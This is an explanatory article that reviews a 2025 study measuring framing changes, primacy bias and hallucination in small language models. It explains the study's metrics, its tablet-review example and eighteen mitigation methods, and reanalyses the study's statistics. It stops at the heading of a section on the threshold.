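# Reducing framing changes, primacy bias and hallucination together in language model outputs

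## The three distortions and how they are measured

People use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize product reviews, interviews and medical notes, and to check whether news is true. The output may differ from the source in ways that a reader who has only the output cannot detect. In a framing change, the output's tone is warmer or colder than the source's. In primacy bias, the summary draws mostly on the opening of the source. Hallucination covers both false statements and statements the source does not support.

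*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured all three distortions in six models, most of them small and all of them old by the standards of late 2026. On average, 26.42% of summaries changed the sentiment of their source and 10.12% overemphasized its beginning, and the models hallucinated on 60.33% of questions about news from after their training. The researchers then tried eighteen methods of reducing the distortions. UC San Diego's own account of the work, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that none was universally effective and that some made the models less reliable in other respects.

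One reason may be that most of the methods target a single distortion. The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (July 2025) includes nine methods for primacy bias alone, three for hallucination alone and two for framing alone. Two more target both primacy bias and framing, and the remaining two are general-purpose prompts. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they designed most of the methods "with one specific issue in mind", and they leave more general techniques to future work. A joint mitigation, meaning a method or combination of methods that reduces several distortions without worsening any, is therefore still missing. Running several targeted methods at once may not produce one, since they all work on the same few sentences of output, and a change that improves one property of a summary can damage another.

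### Framing change

In psychology, a framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1981. News researchers use "framing" more broadly. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) defines it as the selective emphasis and omission through which a headline or summary shapes how readers understand an event. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) works with three kinds of framing edit, which change the words that carry a judgement, how a sentence presents who did what, and what the text makes prominent. "Police shot a protester" and "a protester died after a clash with police" could both be true of the same event. A framing change needs no false statement, so a fact-checker could pass it.

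Alessa and colleagues measure something narrower, the overall sentiment. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, receives a text with a request to classify its framing as positive, negative or neutral and to answer with the label only. It does this for every source and every summary. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

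Here n is the number of summaries, and I equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 14.5% on 1,000 Amazon reviews, so about 145 of its summaries had a different label from the review.

Outright reversals are rare. In the July figures, no model turned more than 2.2% of texts from negative to positive or more than 1.8% from positive to negative, and the most common change in the Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. The fraction counts that change the same as a reversal, and it leaves out any shift within one label. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) describe such flattening in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They note that a model further trained on human preferences may state a fact plainly where another model writes "deeply concerning".

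### Primacy bias

In psychology, primacy bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what one encounters first. The equivalent in a summariser, based on the definition of positional bias in *ThreadSumm* (2026), is reliance on where information appears in the input rather than on its importance. Input order can then determine whose views the summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make a summary favour whichever group came first.

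To measure the bias, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into three equal parts. They turn each part, and the summary, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is higher the closer the texts are in content. Between a summary and one part of its source it is the coverage similarity, a proxy for how much of that part the summary keeps. With b for the coverage similarity of the first third and m for that of the middle third, the primacy score is

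ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(b > m + 0.05)

or, in words, the share of summaries whose similarity to the first third exceeds their similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Amazon reviews, b averaged 0.855 and m averaged 0.837. That gap of 0.018 is well under the threshold, but 7.0% of the individual summaries crossed it.

The score excludes the last third of the source. In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explained that they wanted to separate primacy bias from recency bias, which favours the end of a text, and they called the threshold of 0.05 "a simple heuristic". The formula also doesn't account for importance, so a good summary of a news story could count as biased because news stories often put the main facts first. The group chose reviews and interviews because they assumed that every part of such texts is relevant.

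### Hallucination

The word "hallucination" has two meanings. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how, as models became more capable, the term broadened from text not grounded in the input to untrue text in general.

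A faithfulness hallucination is an output that the supplied source does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary in which the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) distinguishes such errors, which contradict the source, from errors that add something the source does not contain.

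A factuality hallucination is an output that is false about the world, whatever the source contains. The Ebola summary is both unfaithful and false, but an output can be one without the other. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage claiming that water is odourless would be true but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false if it repeats a mistake in its source. A mitigation that pushes a model towards what it learned in training might therefore prevent one kind of hallucination but cause the other.

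Alessa and colleagues test factuality. They collected 2,801 political news items after April 2025, later than the training data of the models, and paired each with a negated version. A model sees one item at a time and must answer "True" or "False", with no option of saying that it does not know. Strict accuracy credits the model with a pair only when both answers are right. With p for the number of pairs,

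S = (1/p) × Σ I("True" for the real item and "False" for the negated one)

The pairing guards against response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the question. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was right about 98% of the negated items but only 9% of the real ones, because it answered "False" to nearly everything. Its strict accuracy was 8%. Random guessing would score 25%, which is also higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 21%. The group ran the same test on 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020 and used the difference in strict accuracy between old and new items as a sign of how much a model's answers worsen beyond its training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26% on the old items and 21% on the new ones.

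The study measures framing and primacy in summaries, but hallucination in one-word verdicts on news. It does not report how often a summary contained something its source did not support.

### Biased models and biased readers

Many studies of "cognitive bias" in language models instead treat the model like the human subject in a psychology experiment and test whether it chooses badly. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on multiple-choice decisions built around eight human biases, including framing and anchoring. The answers were consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances.

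A summary can bias its reader even when the model has made no choice of its own. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, define the harm by what the reader loses. Take a doctor who reads a model's summary before choosing a treatment. Let R* be the average payoff if the doctor draws the right inference from the information in the text, and R the average payoff of the decisions that the doctor in fact makes after reading that particular wording. Where R is lower than R*, the wording has done damage, and R* − R is its size. Their example is a set of trial data that a model could report as "70% of patients improve" or as "30% of patients experience adverse effects". (The two are not quite equivalent, since a patient who fails to improve need not have suffered an adverse effect, but the idea is clear enough.)

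The measures of Alessa and colleagues belong with the second question, but they count changes in a text that could bias a reader, not the effect on readers. The July version assumed that a change of framing biases people. The published version adds an experiment, in which people chose products more often after reading summaries with a more positive framing than after reading the original reviews.

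### The tablet review

To illustrate a framing change, Alessa and colleagues print a customer's review of a Samsung tablet next to a summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. In the review of about 220 words, the customer first calls the tablet fun and useful for the price, and praises its custom homepages, choice of wallpaper and many apps. The customer then complains about the 8 GB of storage, an extra drive that does not integrate with the tablet, and a manual that does not help with the problem. Despite occasional connection issues, the customer still mostly enjoys the tablet and finds it fast, light and attractive. The last paragraph, however, begins "I am returning the tablet." The disappointed customer says that the storage is too small, the speakers are unimpressive and the battery drains, and plans to try a Nexus 7.

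In the four-sentence summary, the customer enjoyed the tablet's customisation and apps but found the storage insufficient and the extra storage cumbersome and unreliable. Connection issues and battery drain were also drawbacks. The customer is returning the tablet and getting a Nexus 7 next. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a framing change.

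The summary shows little sign of the other two distortions, hallucination and primacy bias. The review supports every statement in the summary, although the summary omits that the connection issues occur "from time to time". The summary also doesn't favour the beginning of the review, at least to a human reader. The opening praise takes up almost exactly the first third of the review by word count but gets only one clause in the summary, and most of the summary's other points appear in the review's last paragraph.

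The remaining distortion is the framing change, and it is far from clear that the summary is at fault. Praise takes up about a third of the words in the review and about a quarter of those in the summary, which omits the speed, the looks and the continuing enjoyment. This shift towards the negative is real but small, yet the labels differ by a whole category. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the method forces a single label on texts that mix good and bad points, and the tablet review is one of these texts. If mixing praise and complaint makes a text neutral, the summary should be neutral too. If the customer's verdict decides the label, the review was negative from the start, because its author is sending the tablet back. Applying either rule to both texts removes the framing change.

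Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive. The labels agreed with the stars 92% of the time. The paper prints the tablet review without its star rating, which would have helped to check the label. But a customer who is returning the product would probably give it fewer than three stars, so the "neutral" label on the review is more likely to be the mistake. This matters when designing a remedy, because a method could get a "neutral" label for this summary by leaving out the return, which is probably what another shopper would most want to know.

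### Where a mitigation can act

The easiest way to intervene is to change the prompt, which anyone using the model can do, though the model may not comply. In their self-awareness prompt, Alessa and colleagues tell the model that it is an unbiased summariser and ask it to preserve the original sentiment and not to omit the middle of the text.

A user can also split or reorder the input. In Weighted Summaries, the model summarises the beginning, middle and end of the source separately, keeping each summary within about a third of the total length, and the program then joins them. Position-Invariant Shuffle puts the source's sentences in random order, so that a sentence's position is unrelated to its role in the text. However, the model then has to read jumbled text.

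Decoding is the step in which a model turns its token probabilities into text. Weighted Token Decoding multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 and doubles the probability of keywords from the middle of the source. In a summary of the tablet review, words like "insufficient" and "unreliable" would become less likely, even where they were accurate. Mirostat Decoding adjusts the randomness of the choice after every token to keep the text at a steady level of unpredictability. Such methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services offer only in part.

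Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. Activation steering adds a vector to them while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as a gloomy tone. None of the eighteen methods works directly on activations.

Finally, training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to write what people prefer, while a penalty limits how far it moves from an earlier version of itself. Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed that penalty for words that carry sentiment and reported 18% to 22% less flattening of emotion. Word overlap with reference summaries stayed within half a point of the standard method's. They measured only sentiment and overlap, so they would not have detected a side effect on primacy bias or hallucination.

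Remedies for a single distortion can be applied at several of these points. For positional bias, *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) lists training, changes to a model's attention (the mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other), reordering and prompts. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) tested training on documents with their parts shuffled, and also checked whether this made other aspects of the output worse. Shuffling reduced the positional bias in the evidence the models selected, but the evidence and citations were of lower quality than after training on documents in their normal order.

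## A comparison of eighteen methods

Alessa and colleagues compared eighteen methods. Fifteen change how a model writes a summary, and three change how it checks a news item. They scored the fifteen on framing changes and primacy bias, and the three on hallucination. Every mitigation score below comes from the July 2025 version of the paper, which has the full table of results.

### Texts, news items and models

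For the summaries, the group used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from MediaSum, a collection of transcripts from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. No text was longer than 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The July version describes both sets as random samples. In September 2025, however, Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had chosen the 1,000 longest reviews within the limit, because earlier work had found stronger primacy bias in long inputs. They gave an average length of 2,180 for the reviews and 1,166 for the interviews, presumably in tokens, and a minimum of 790 for the reviews. The tablet review has only about 220 words and would be too short for that set, so it's not quite clear which reviews the scores describe.

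The recent news items came from nine outlets, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*. A program negated each item, and the group checked the negations by hand. One reviewer objected that some political events are predictable, such as a president continuing a known term, so a model could get them right without having seen the news. The group accepted this as a limitation.

The group tested the mitigations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. The December abstract mentions three model families, but in the July table the third family, OpenAI's GPT, has only a baseline score. According to the group's list, the training data of the three tested models ended between March 2023 and October 2024. Models this old and small are a poor guide to how much a current model distorts, but they can still show whether a remedy for one fault affects another.

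At the reviewers' request, the group later added baselines for two newer models, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma-3-27B from Google. Qwen3-4B changed the framing of 45.9% of the interviews and 27.8% of the reviews, and Gemma-3-27B changed 41.9% and 26.5%. Qwen3-4B had primacy scores of 13.0% on interviews and 19.6% on reviews, and Gemma-3-27B had 17.6% and 23.7%. No model in the July version had a primacy score above 7.6%. Nearly all the new results are much worse than the old ones, although Alessa and colleagues called them consistent. The exception is framing on reviews, where Phi-3 had already reached 34.5%.

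Adding these two models also raised the headline figures between versions. The July averages were 21.86% for framing and 5.94% for primacy. Including their baseline results gives exactly the December averages of 26.42% and 10.12%. The group ran no mitigations on either model.

No one seems to have repeated the eighteen-method comparison on 2026 models. The nearest later work on primacy is *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three articles about abortion (one for, one neutral, one against) in all six possible orders. Judged by similarity in meaning, the summaries showed a significant primacy effect whichever stance came first. On framing, Pastorino and Moosavi revised their benchmark of news summaries in May 2026. Both works concern the distortions rather than the comparison of remedies.

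### Five methods in detail

The July version singles out five methods for summaries. The table gives their scores for Llama-3-8B. Coverage is the average similarity of the summary to all three thirds of the source. Higher coverage is better, and lower is better for all other scores.

| Method | Coverage, reviews | Primacy, reviews | Framing change, reviews | Primacy, interviews | Framing change, interviews |
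|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 21.9% |
| Weighted Summaries | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 9.0% | 26.6% |
| Mirostat Decoding | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% | 18.3% | 31.3% |
| Position-Invariant Shuffle | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 27.0% |
| Weighted Token Decoding | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% | 18.1% | 24.9% |
| Self-Awareness Prompt | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 21.0% |

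**Weighted Summaries** summarizes the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, giving them 33%, 34% and 33% of the total length. In a summary of the tablet review, the opening praise would get about a third of the space instead of a single clause. That could keep the summary's label neutral, but it would also give the customer's homepages and wallpaper as much space as the decision to return the tablet.

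The method raised coverage more than any other, but the primacy score more than doubled. Summaries became more similar to every third of the source. The average gap between similarity to the first third and similarity to the middle third grew only slightly, from 0.018 to 0.021, but more individual summaries crossed the threshold of 0.05.

**Mirostat Decoding** works through a setting called temperature. At a higher temperature, unlikely words get a better chance. After each token, the program works out how surprising the token was. If the model had given it a probability p, the surprise is

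s = −log p

The program compares this with a target of 2.0 and updates a running value μ, from which it sets the temperature T for the next token:

new μ = μ − 0.1 × (s − 2.0)

T = exp(new μ)

Suppose the model has just written a word it gave a probability of 90%. The surprise, using natural logarithms, is 0.11, well below the target, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. The value μ rises by 0.19 and the temperature by about 21%, so the next word is likely to be less predictable. After a word with a probability of 1%, the surprise is 4.6 and the temperature falls by about 23%.

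Mirostat's rule does not depend on tone or on where information appears in the source. The researchers reasoned that a steady level of unpredictability could stop the model from concentrating on the first sentences. But a summariser that regularly picks low-probability words may drift from its source in other ways. The baseline did not use random sampling, so the difference in randomness was probably large. On the interviews, Mirostat had the highest rate of framing changes of all fifteen methods for each of the three models.

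The group used **Position-Invariant Shuffle** mainly to diagnose how much the models rely on the order of sentences. They told the models in the prompt that the text was out of order. Framing changes rose from 14.5% to 21.2%, which makes sense for reviews whose verdict depends on that order. After a shuffle, "I am returning the tablet" could appear among the praise, and "I still really enjoy it most of the time" could come last.

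**Weighted Token Decoding** adjusts the probabilities of individual words as the model generates text. Suppose the model is about to describe the tablet's storage, with a probability of 50% for "insufficient", 30% for "modest" and 20% for all other words together. The method multiplies the probability of "insufficient" by 0.3, reducing it to 15%. After rescaling so that the total is again 100%, "insufficient" has 23% and "modest" has 46%. The customer wrote that 8 GB "is just not enough", so "modest" would be less accurate here. The method also boosts keywords from the middle of the source, but the primacy score still rose to 18.4%.

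The **Self-Awareness Prompt** needs almost no extra computation, since it only adds an instruction. On reviews, Llama-3-8B had its highest primacy score with this method, although the prompt is one of the few that explicitly mention the middle of the input.

### The other ten methods for summaries

Four more methods use prompts. In Chain-of-Thought Prompting, the model describes the beginning, middle and end of the text before it writes the summary. The Cloze-Style Prompt gives the model a form with a blank to fill in for each part. In Self-Help Debias, the model writes a draft, criticises its coverage and rewrites it. Cognitive Counterfactual Simulation also starts from a draft, but the model predicts how primacy or framing bias would distort it and revises it to avoid this.

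Two methods rearrange the input. Partial Summaries Ensemble resembles Weighted Summaries, except that the model merges the partial summaries itself in a second pass, which gives it another chance to favour whatever comes first. In Attention-Sort Re-ordering, the program estimates how much attention the model pays to each paragraph and moves the neglected ones. The July version describes an order from least to most attended, which would put the neglected paragraphs first, but says that this moves them later in the text.

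The remaining four methods work during decoding. Forced Balanced Coverage multiplies the probability of words from neglected sections by 1.5 until the beginning and end of the source have nearly equal coverage. The primacy score, however, compares the beginning with the middle, so the method could stop while the middle still has too little coverage. Rejection Sampling blocks the most likely token if it would make coverage less balanced, and chooses among the next candidates.

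Self-Debias Decoding runs the model twice at each step, the second time after a short text that names the unwanted bias. It then lowers the probability of tokens that became more likely in the second run. If a token has a probability of 20% in the first run and 40% in the second, the program multiplies the first probability by exp(10 × (0.2 − 0.4)), or about 0.14. In the Local-Explanation Guard, the model explains its choice of token, and the program rejects the token if the explanation mentions ignoring the middle or reversing the sentiment. This check only works if the explanation is accurate.

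### Ninety results

Applying fifteen methods to three models and two sets of texts gives 90 combinations, each with a framing score and a primacy score. The table shows how many of the fifteen methods scored better than the baseline.

| Model and texts | Fewer framing changes | Less primacy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
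| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 27 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

Mirostat with Phi-3 on reviews was the only combination that improved on both measures. Framing changes fell from 34.5% to 33.2%, and the primacy score from 5.4% to 4.2%. The study ran each combination only once and did not test the mitigations for significance, so one small improvement among 90 results could easily be luck. On the interviews, Mirostat with Phi-3 raised framing changes from 26.2% to 34.3% and the primacy score from 4.9% to 8.7%.

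More than half of the framing improvements come from Phi-3 on reviews, where every method helped, even shuffling the sentences. Phi-3 had by far the worst baseline on reviews, mostly because it turned positive reviews into neutral summaries. Its best result there, 22.5%, was worse than any of Llama-3-8B's results on reviews. Everywhere else, no method lowered the framing score by more than 1.3 percentage points.

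A method's stated target also made little difference. The four of the fifteen methods that target framing, alone or with primacy bias, reduced framing changes in 7 of 24 combinations (29%), and the other eleven did so in 20 of 66 (30%). The eleven methods that target primacy bias reduced it in 1 of 66 combinations. Alessa and colleagues concluded that Weighted Summaries and Mirostat "showed promise" against both framing changes and positional bias. Their table doesn't support this for positional bias, since Weighted Summaries raised the primacy score in all six combinations and Mirostat raised it in five.

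The methods may not have caused all of this extra primacy bias. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, the five prompt-based methods all had an average similarity to the first third of 0.909, and their primacy scores were between 21.8% and 22.9%. The baseline had 0.855 and 7.0%. Methods as different as a warning about bias, a form with blanks and a rewrite after self-criticism are unlikely to have all had the same large effect. More likely, the mitigated runs had something in common that the baseline lacked, perhaps longer summaries. Readers can't check this explanation because the July version doesn't include the baseline prompt for the summaries or compare their lengths.

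Comparing the methods with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the baseline. On reviews, Weighted Summaries had a lower primacy score than the Self-Awareness Prompt for all three models, by 3 to 8 points, and its framing scores were no worse. On interviews, its primacy score was lower by 6 to 11 points, but it changed the framing of 3 to 8.5 more summaries in every 100.

There is some evidence that the two goals conflict, but only on the interviews. One possible reason is that a review gives one author's opinion, while an interview is an exchange, so cutting an interview into thirds can separate an alarming question from a reassuring answer. The group suggests more generally that redistributing attention across the input can disrupt how a model keeps its sentiment consistent.

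### Why a remedy for reviews can fail on interviews

For Llama-3-8B, Weighted Token Decoding had the best framing score on reviews, 13.6% against a baseline of 14.5%. On interviews it made framing worse, from 21.9% to 24.9%. The difference may be due to the direction the summaries were drifting before the method was applied.

On reviews, 6.7% of the baseline summaries went from positive to neutral, and all changes towards a more negative label made up 8.0 of the 14.5 percentage points. Making negative words less likely could prevent some of these changes. On interviews, 8.0% of the summaries went from neutral to negative, but 8.9% went from negative to neutral. Fewer negative words would make the second change more common, because a summary that had correctly kept the negative tone of an interview about, say, a war could become neutral. There are probably many more opportunities for this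 error in interviews about the news than in product reviews, which tend to be favourable.

The evidence for harm on interviews is stronger than the evidence for benefit on reviews. Llama-3-8B improved on reviews by nine summaries in 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points. If the two runs were independent samples, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about three percentage points, though the true margin may be narrower because both runs used the same reviews. Phi-3 improved much more on reviews, from 34.5% to 25.0%, but Llama-3.2-3B got worse, from 14.9% to 18.9%. All three models got worse on interviews, with Llama-3.2-3B going from 22.1% to 29.6%. But the July version breaks down the changes by direction only for the baselines, so it does not show whether the additional changes were from negative to neutral.

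Boosting negative words instead would not solve the problem, because the interview summaries drift in both directions. Pushing them all the same way would correct some and make others worse. A remedy would have to account for the tone of each source. The Self-Awareness Prompt does this crudely, by asking the model to preserve the original sentiment. It was the only method that reduced framing changes on interviews for all three models, though only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On reviews, the same prompt coincided with an increase in framing changes from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B.

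### Three prompts for fact-checking

The other three methods change the prompt that asks for a verdict on a news item. Prompt Calibration adds the rule that the model should answer "True" only if it is completely certain and "False" if it has any doubt. The group classes this as a form of chain-of-thought prompting, but the model must answer in one word, so it cannot write out any reasoning. Knowledge Boundary Awareness gives the model its training cutoff date and asks for a prediction about anything later. With Epistemic Tagging, the model labels its verdict "High Confidence" or "Low Confidence".

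The next table shows results for news from after the training cutoff. The "Discrimination" column gives Youden's index, which is the accuracy on real items plus the accuracy on negated items, minus 100.

| Model | Prompt | Real items correct | Negated items correct | Discrimination | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Baseline | 75% | 42% | 17 | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt Calibration | 36% | 84% | 20 | 22% |
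| Llama-3-8B | Knowledge Boundary Awareness | 50% | 63% | 13 | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | Epistemic Tagging | 78% | 37% | 15 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Baseline | 35% | 72% | 7 | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompt Calibration | 46% | 63% | 9 | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Knowledge Boundary Awareness | 15% | 94% | 9 | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Epistemic Tagging | 53% | 64% | 17 | 23% |
| Phi-3-mini | Baseline | 9% | 98% | 7 | 8% |
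| Phi-3-mini | Prompt Calibration | 3% | 99% | 2 | 3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Knowledge Boundary Awareness | 2% | 99% | 1 | 2% |
| Phi-3-mini | Epistemic Tagging | 53% | 70% | 23 | 29% |

The index helps to separate response bias from the ability to tell true from false. A model that answers "False" to everything gets 0% of the real items right and 100% of the negated ones, so its index is 0. Tossing a coin also gives 0, and a perfect fact-checker would score 100.

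Because the items come in pairs, the index also equals the share of pairs the model got entirely right minus the share it got exactly backwards. At baseline, Llama-3-8B got 21% of pairs entirely right and therefore 4% backwards. In the remaining 75%, it gave the same answer to a news item and its negation. Random guessing would get 25% right and 25% backwards, so Llama-3-8B did better than guessing on the index, even though its strict accuracy was lower.

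With Prompt Calibration, response bias can change a lot while discrimination hardly changes. Llama-3-8B answered "True" to about two-thirds of all items at baseline and about a quarter under the stricter rules. Its accuracy doubled on negated news and halved on real news, but the index rose by only three points and strict accuracy by one. Phi-3 was already answering "False" to nearly everything, and a rule favouring "False" made it worse.

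Knowledge Boundary Awareness had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B. Alessa and colleagues describe the better detection of falsified news as a significant improvement. But on news from after its knowledge cutoff, the model gained 21 points on falsified items and lost 25 on real ones, so it became worse at telling them apart.

Epistemic Tagging had the best results. It raised strict accuracy from 8% to 29% for Phi-3 and from 15% to 23% for Llama-3.2-3B (the running text gives the latter's baseline as 13%), but lowered it from 21% to 19% for Llama-3-8B. The index shows the same pattern, rising from 7 to 23 for Phi-3, which looks like a real improvement in discrimination.

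A model that almost never answers "True" cannot get a high index, however well it distinguishes the items. At baseline, Phi-3 answered "True" to about 5.5% of them, and at that rate the index cannot exceed 11. Psychologists allow for this with another measure, d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each item produces some impression of plausibility and that the model answers "True" when the impression is above a threshold. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions from real and negated items, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

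Calculated from the published accuracies, d′ for Phi-3 is about 0.7 at baseline and 0.6 with Epistemic Tagging. On this measure, Phi-3 became more likely to answer "True" but no better at distinguishing true from false. That shift still helps, since a fact-checker that rejects 91% of real news is useless. For Llama-3.2-3B, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.4, so some of its improvement may come from better discrimination.

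The confidence tags can't explain the result for Phi-3. For items dated after the cutoff, Phi-3 marked 98.1% of its answers on real ones and 95.4% on negated ones as high confidence. The figures for Llama-3-8B were 98.3% and 99.9%. These tags are nearly always the same, so they give a reader very little information. Llama-3.2-3B used the low tag more often, but not sensibly. It marked 24.6% of its answers on older negated items as high confidence and 83.3% on recent ones, which it could not have seen in training.

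The results on older news also cast doubt on what the test measures. At baseline, the index for Llama-3-8B was 20 before the cutoff and 17 after it. For Phi-3 it was 11 and 7, and for Llama-3.2-3B it was 6 and 7. If the models had relied mostly on what they had learned about events, the articles from 2016 to 2020 should have been much easier. Perhaps they relied largely on how plausible an item sounded, since news reports rarely announce things like "the president did not sign the bill".

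Response bias also affects the hallucination rate reported in the December abstract. That rate, 60.33%, is exactly the average share of real items that the three models called false in the July table (25%, 65% and 91%), so it appears to exclude the negated items. A model that answered "True" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero by this count. If every pair with at least one mistake counted as a failure, the average would be about 85%.

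### The missing three-way test

Alessa and colleagues write that each method "involves trade-offs among all biases", but they scored no method on all three distortions. They did not score the fifteen summary methods for hallucination or use the three fact-checking prompts to write summaries. They therefore did not test whether reducing hallucination conflicts with reducing framing changes or primacy bias.

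Position-Invariant Shuffle could cause such a conflict in the tablet review, where the words "Also a battery hog" refer to the Samsung. If the shuffle placed them directly after the sentence that recommends the Kindle for reading books, the summary might say that the Kindle drains its battery quickly. That would be a faithfulness hallucination, which neither the framing score nor the primacy score is designed to detect. Mirostat could introduce unsupported details by making unlikely words more common.

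Hallucination fixes could themselves change the framing. A model that applied Prompt Calibration's rule to a summary and left out everything it had any doubt about might drop the tablet's occasional connection issues, making the review sound more favourable. Confidence tags might make a customer's firm complaint sound tentative. The comparison has no data on whether either happens.

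## What the measures capture and what readers do

Both the framing score and the primacy score got worse for most combinations of method, model and text type. The remedies may work against each other, but a score can also rise by chance or because the summaries changed in some other way that the formula counts.

### The shuffle as a control

Position-Invariant Shuffle gives the model a text with its sentences in random order, so it can serve as a control for the primacy score. If the score measured only position, shuffling should lower it. Instead, the score rose by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points for all three models on both reviews and interviews. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, it rose from 7.0% at baseline to 11.5%.

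The interpretation of the shuffled runs depends on whether the researchers cut the original or the shuffled text into thirds. Alessa and colleagues define the thirds as parts of the "original context" and do not mention a different rule for the shuffled runs. If they used the original order, the model did not see the opening of the review first, and any remaining preference for that opening must come from its content. This is plausible because openings often name the product and give an overall impression. The tablet review, for example, begins by calling the tablet fun and useful for the price, which belongs in a summary wherever it appears.

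If they instead cut up the shuffled text, each third would be a random mix of sentences. Differences in content would average out, and any remaining preference for the first third would be due to position. The first reading fits the wording better, and it implies that the primacy score partly reflects content.

Position probably still matters. The shuffle's score was about half that of the five prompt-based methods, which are a safer comparison than the baseline. On the first reading, perhaps half of the apparent primacy bias in the prompted summaries came from the order of the text and half from what the openings contained.

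### Average preference and spread

The primacy score counts summaries whose similarity to the first third exceeds their similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. A larger average gap raises the score. A wider spread of gaps around the same average also raises it, because more summaries then pass the threshold in both directions and the score counts only those more similar to the first third.

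The shuffle had a smaller average gap than the baseline (0.011 versus 0.018) but a higher primacy score, so the spread must have grown.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If the gaps follow a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ, then

primacy score = 1 − Φ((0.05 − g)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. At baseline the score is 7.0%, and 7.0% of a bell curve lies more than 1.48 standard deviations above the average. So σ is (0.05 − 0.018)/1.48, or about 0.022. The table repeats this calculation for four methods, using Llama-3-8B on reviews. The last column shows what the score would have been if only the average gap had changed.

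| Method | Average gap | Estimated spread (σ) | Primacy score | Score with the baseline's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.018 | 0.022 | 7.0% | 7% |
| Weighted Summaries | 0.021 | 0.028 | 15.1% | 9% |
| Mirostat Decoding | 0.020 | 0.030 | 15.5% | 8% |
| Position-Invariant Shuffle | 0.011 | 0.032 | 11.5% | 4% |
| Self-Awareness Prompt | 0.028 | 0.030 | 22.9% | 16% |

Two checks suggest that the bell curve is a fair approximation. In their replies to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report a t-statistic of 28.3 from a paired t-test for the baseline, which implies a spread of 0.020. A second primacy column in the July table apparently gives the share of summaries with any preference for the first third. The curve predicts 63% for the shuffle and 83% for the Self-Awareness Prompt, close to the table's 64.4% and 83.2%.

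On these estimates, most of the extra "primacy bias" under Weighted Summaries and Mirostat comes from greater variation between summaries. With the Self-Awareness Prompt, however, summaries did lean further towards the opening on average.

It's not clear why the spread grew. The group tested the two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, without any mitigation, and the t-tests imply a spread of about 0.032 on reviews for both, which is as wide as in the mitigated runs of the older model. Both also had high coverage, with an average similarity to the first third above 0.92. So high coverage and a high primacy score can occur together without mitigation, and the older models' baseline runs look unusual. This makes it more likely that something other than the mitigation methods explains the difference between those baselines and the mitigated runs.

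### The threshold and the missing third

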